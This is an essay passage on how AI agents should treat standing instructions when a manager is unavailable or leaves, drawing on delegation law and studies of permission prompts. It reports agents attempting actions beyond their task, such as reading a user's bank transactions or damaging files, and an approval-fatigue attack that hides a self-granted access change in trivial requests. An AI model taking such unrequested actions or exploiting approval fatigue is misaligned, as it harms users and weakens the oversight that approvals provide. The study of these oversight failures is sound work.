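Suppose the date has come and nobody has answered. Let q be the probability that the manager still wants the instruction, s the harm from stopping it if the manager wants it, and r the harm from running it if the manager doesn't. Stopping is better only when (1 − q) × r is greater than q × s. If q is 0.9, running an unwanted instruction has to do more than nine times as much harm as stopping a wanted one for stopping to be better.

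Sending somebody an unnecessary security warning comes nowhere near that, but letting a former team lead keep access to the salary file might reach it. The harm from stopping also depends on how soon people notice. This favours expiry for access rights, because a person who can't open a file will complain within minutes.

Permission to spend, publish or open files should therefore expire by default. Warnings and routine reports should continue past their review date while the agent looks for someone who can answer. The lecture slides from UT Austin give a good rule for permissions, which is never to treat an unavailable operator as having given one. They also recommend that a blocked agent report why it stopped and what it found, and propose a next step that it has prepared but not carried out. For spending, that would be a purchase order ready for approval.

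Before any instruction expires, the agent should also warn the recipient. A line at the top of a report, such as "This is the last weekly report unless someone renews it", gives Ben a chance to object, even if the manager never reads the reminder.

### When the manager has left too

Governments disagree about whether a delegation should continue after the official who made it leaves the post. In Queensland it does, and the law treats whoever now holds or acts in the post as the person who made it, so a new official can revoke a predecessor's delegation. The Australian Public Service Commission applies the same rule to its own delegations and those of agency heads. Botswana Laws' *Public Authorities (Functions)* also keeps existing delegations in force when a function moves from one holder to another, until they expire or someone with the power to revoke them does so.

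An American court reached a similar result about an authorisation dated 5 January 1961. The official who issued it had left office by the time prosecutors filed it with the grand jury on 20 February, and the defendants argued that it had lost its effect. The court called the argument "clearly untenable", in a passage that a Department of Justice legal opinion quotes. The court reasoned that if authority ended with each resignation, every change of administration would create a "chaotic condition".

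Anoka Technical College's *Procedure 1A.2.4 Delegation of Authority* takes the opposite approach, ending delegations when this public college in Minnesota hires a new president or the state college system hires a new chancellor. A new president therefore inherits no forgotten delegations, but staff may be unable to act until somebody signs new forms. Even at the State Department, delegations don't all follow one rule. A transition order from the Department of State (2009) was to expire for each post when a new official filled it, but left all existing delegations in force.

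For an agent, the most useful model is somewhere between the two. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number 1603*, which dates from 1934 or later, concludes that a new Treasurer didn't legally have to reissue a predecessor's delegations. But it calls a chance to review them "highly desirable", and adds that the Attorney-General's Department always gave each new Attorney-General renewal forms to sign. The opinion also shows what happens without such a habit, citing an auditor who had found that many departments couldn't trace the ministerial appointments that allowed their officers to approve supplies. He suspected that senior officials had come to assume they could sign as a matter of course.

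When Ana's manager leaves, the agent should give the new manager one list of the inherited instructions, with each one's original wording, current recipient and last delivery date. Reports and warnings can continue in the meantime. Permissions to spend money or share private information should pause if the new manager hasn't renewed them by a set date.

The new manager will then want to know who can do what.

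| Person | Explain what the instruction meant | Change or widen it | End it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original manager, still in the job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original manager, after leaving | Yes, as evidence | No | No |
| New holder of the manager's job | Only from the records | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, as recipient | No | No | No, but he can decline the reports |

The former manager is still the best source for what "the team lead" meant in January, but no longer has any say over where the company's reports go. Ben can refuse a report, and the agent should then tell the manager instead of choosing someone else. But he can't widen the instruction, because that would let him give himself access to whatever the agent can reach.

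Changes should be in writing. New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2023) accepts email for delegations, and a chief executive can revoke one in writing at any time. The chief executive stays responsible for how the recipient uses the power, so a new manager has good reason to read the list of delegations. Under the US Department of Energy's *Delegation Procedures*, staff who propose an amendment must write it into the existing delegation, highlight it and justify it. An agent is less likely to make mistakes with one up-to-date text than if it has to reconcile the original with later emails.

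### The case against spelling everything out

The full version of the reports instruction takes about 160 words. A manager with thirty instructions would have to write nearly 5,000 words, and few would do it. The extra detail can also go out of date, because the full version depends on a deputy, a directory and a supervisor, none of which appear in the original. Lieber's objection to explaining the soup meat order applies here too, because each clarification leads to another.

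A company can avoid most of this by putting the common parts in one general policy: where agents look up roles, who stands in during a vacancy, and what to do when nobody answers a review. The manager then needs to add only the purpose and any exceptions, as in "Forward the weekly report to whoever leads the Northern team, so they can plan the week." From this, an agent can tell that the instruction follows the role, not the person. Managers should still use the longer form for payments, private information and anything the agent can't undo.

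Managers may also try to save effort by writing "check with me first" everywhere. This tends to fail because of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But Anthropic also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the prompts. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

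Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a manager would. The check also might not catch an email to the wrong recipient. It screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and an email to a former team lead at the same company may not seem to be any of these.

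However, asking people fewer questions doesn't automatically make their answers more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those a language model had flagged. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

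| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Decided on flagged actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group, 133 had a person's approval. Fatigue alone can't explain this, because they saw far fewer prompts than the first group. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already done the checking. Yan recruited part of this group separately instead of assigning everyone at random, and the difference between this group and the second wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups said they had a lot of control, so a manager's sense of being in charge is poor evidence that the approvals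 work.

A manager who already knows the answer should write it into the instruction. "Never include salaries" is better than "Ask me before including salaries", because the second postpones the decision to a time when the manager may be busy.

When it is worth asking a user to approve a change, the question should describe the change's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. "Change recipient 1182 to 2047?" is unclear in the same way. "From 6 July, Ben will get the weekly report instead of Ana" is much easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts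 should also show whether the user can recover from the action, which is usually impossible once an email is sent.

According to the same study, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An agent shouldn't conclude from fifty approvals that it may now choose recipients on its own. OpenClaw's 30-day review period for posts depends on much the same inference.

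Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of single permission requests. Rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a different approach, but the gap suggests that a manager would read one list of changes after a reorganisation more carefully than thirty separate prompts. The manager may not need to approve routine changes at all if they can see them and step in. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

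The Singapore document also warns of attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Dan could report a dozen genuine but trivial role changes and then slip in his own appointment as team lead. Grouping the changes into one question would only hide his appointment in a longer list, so the agent should ask separately about any change that gives access to the salary file.
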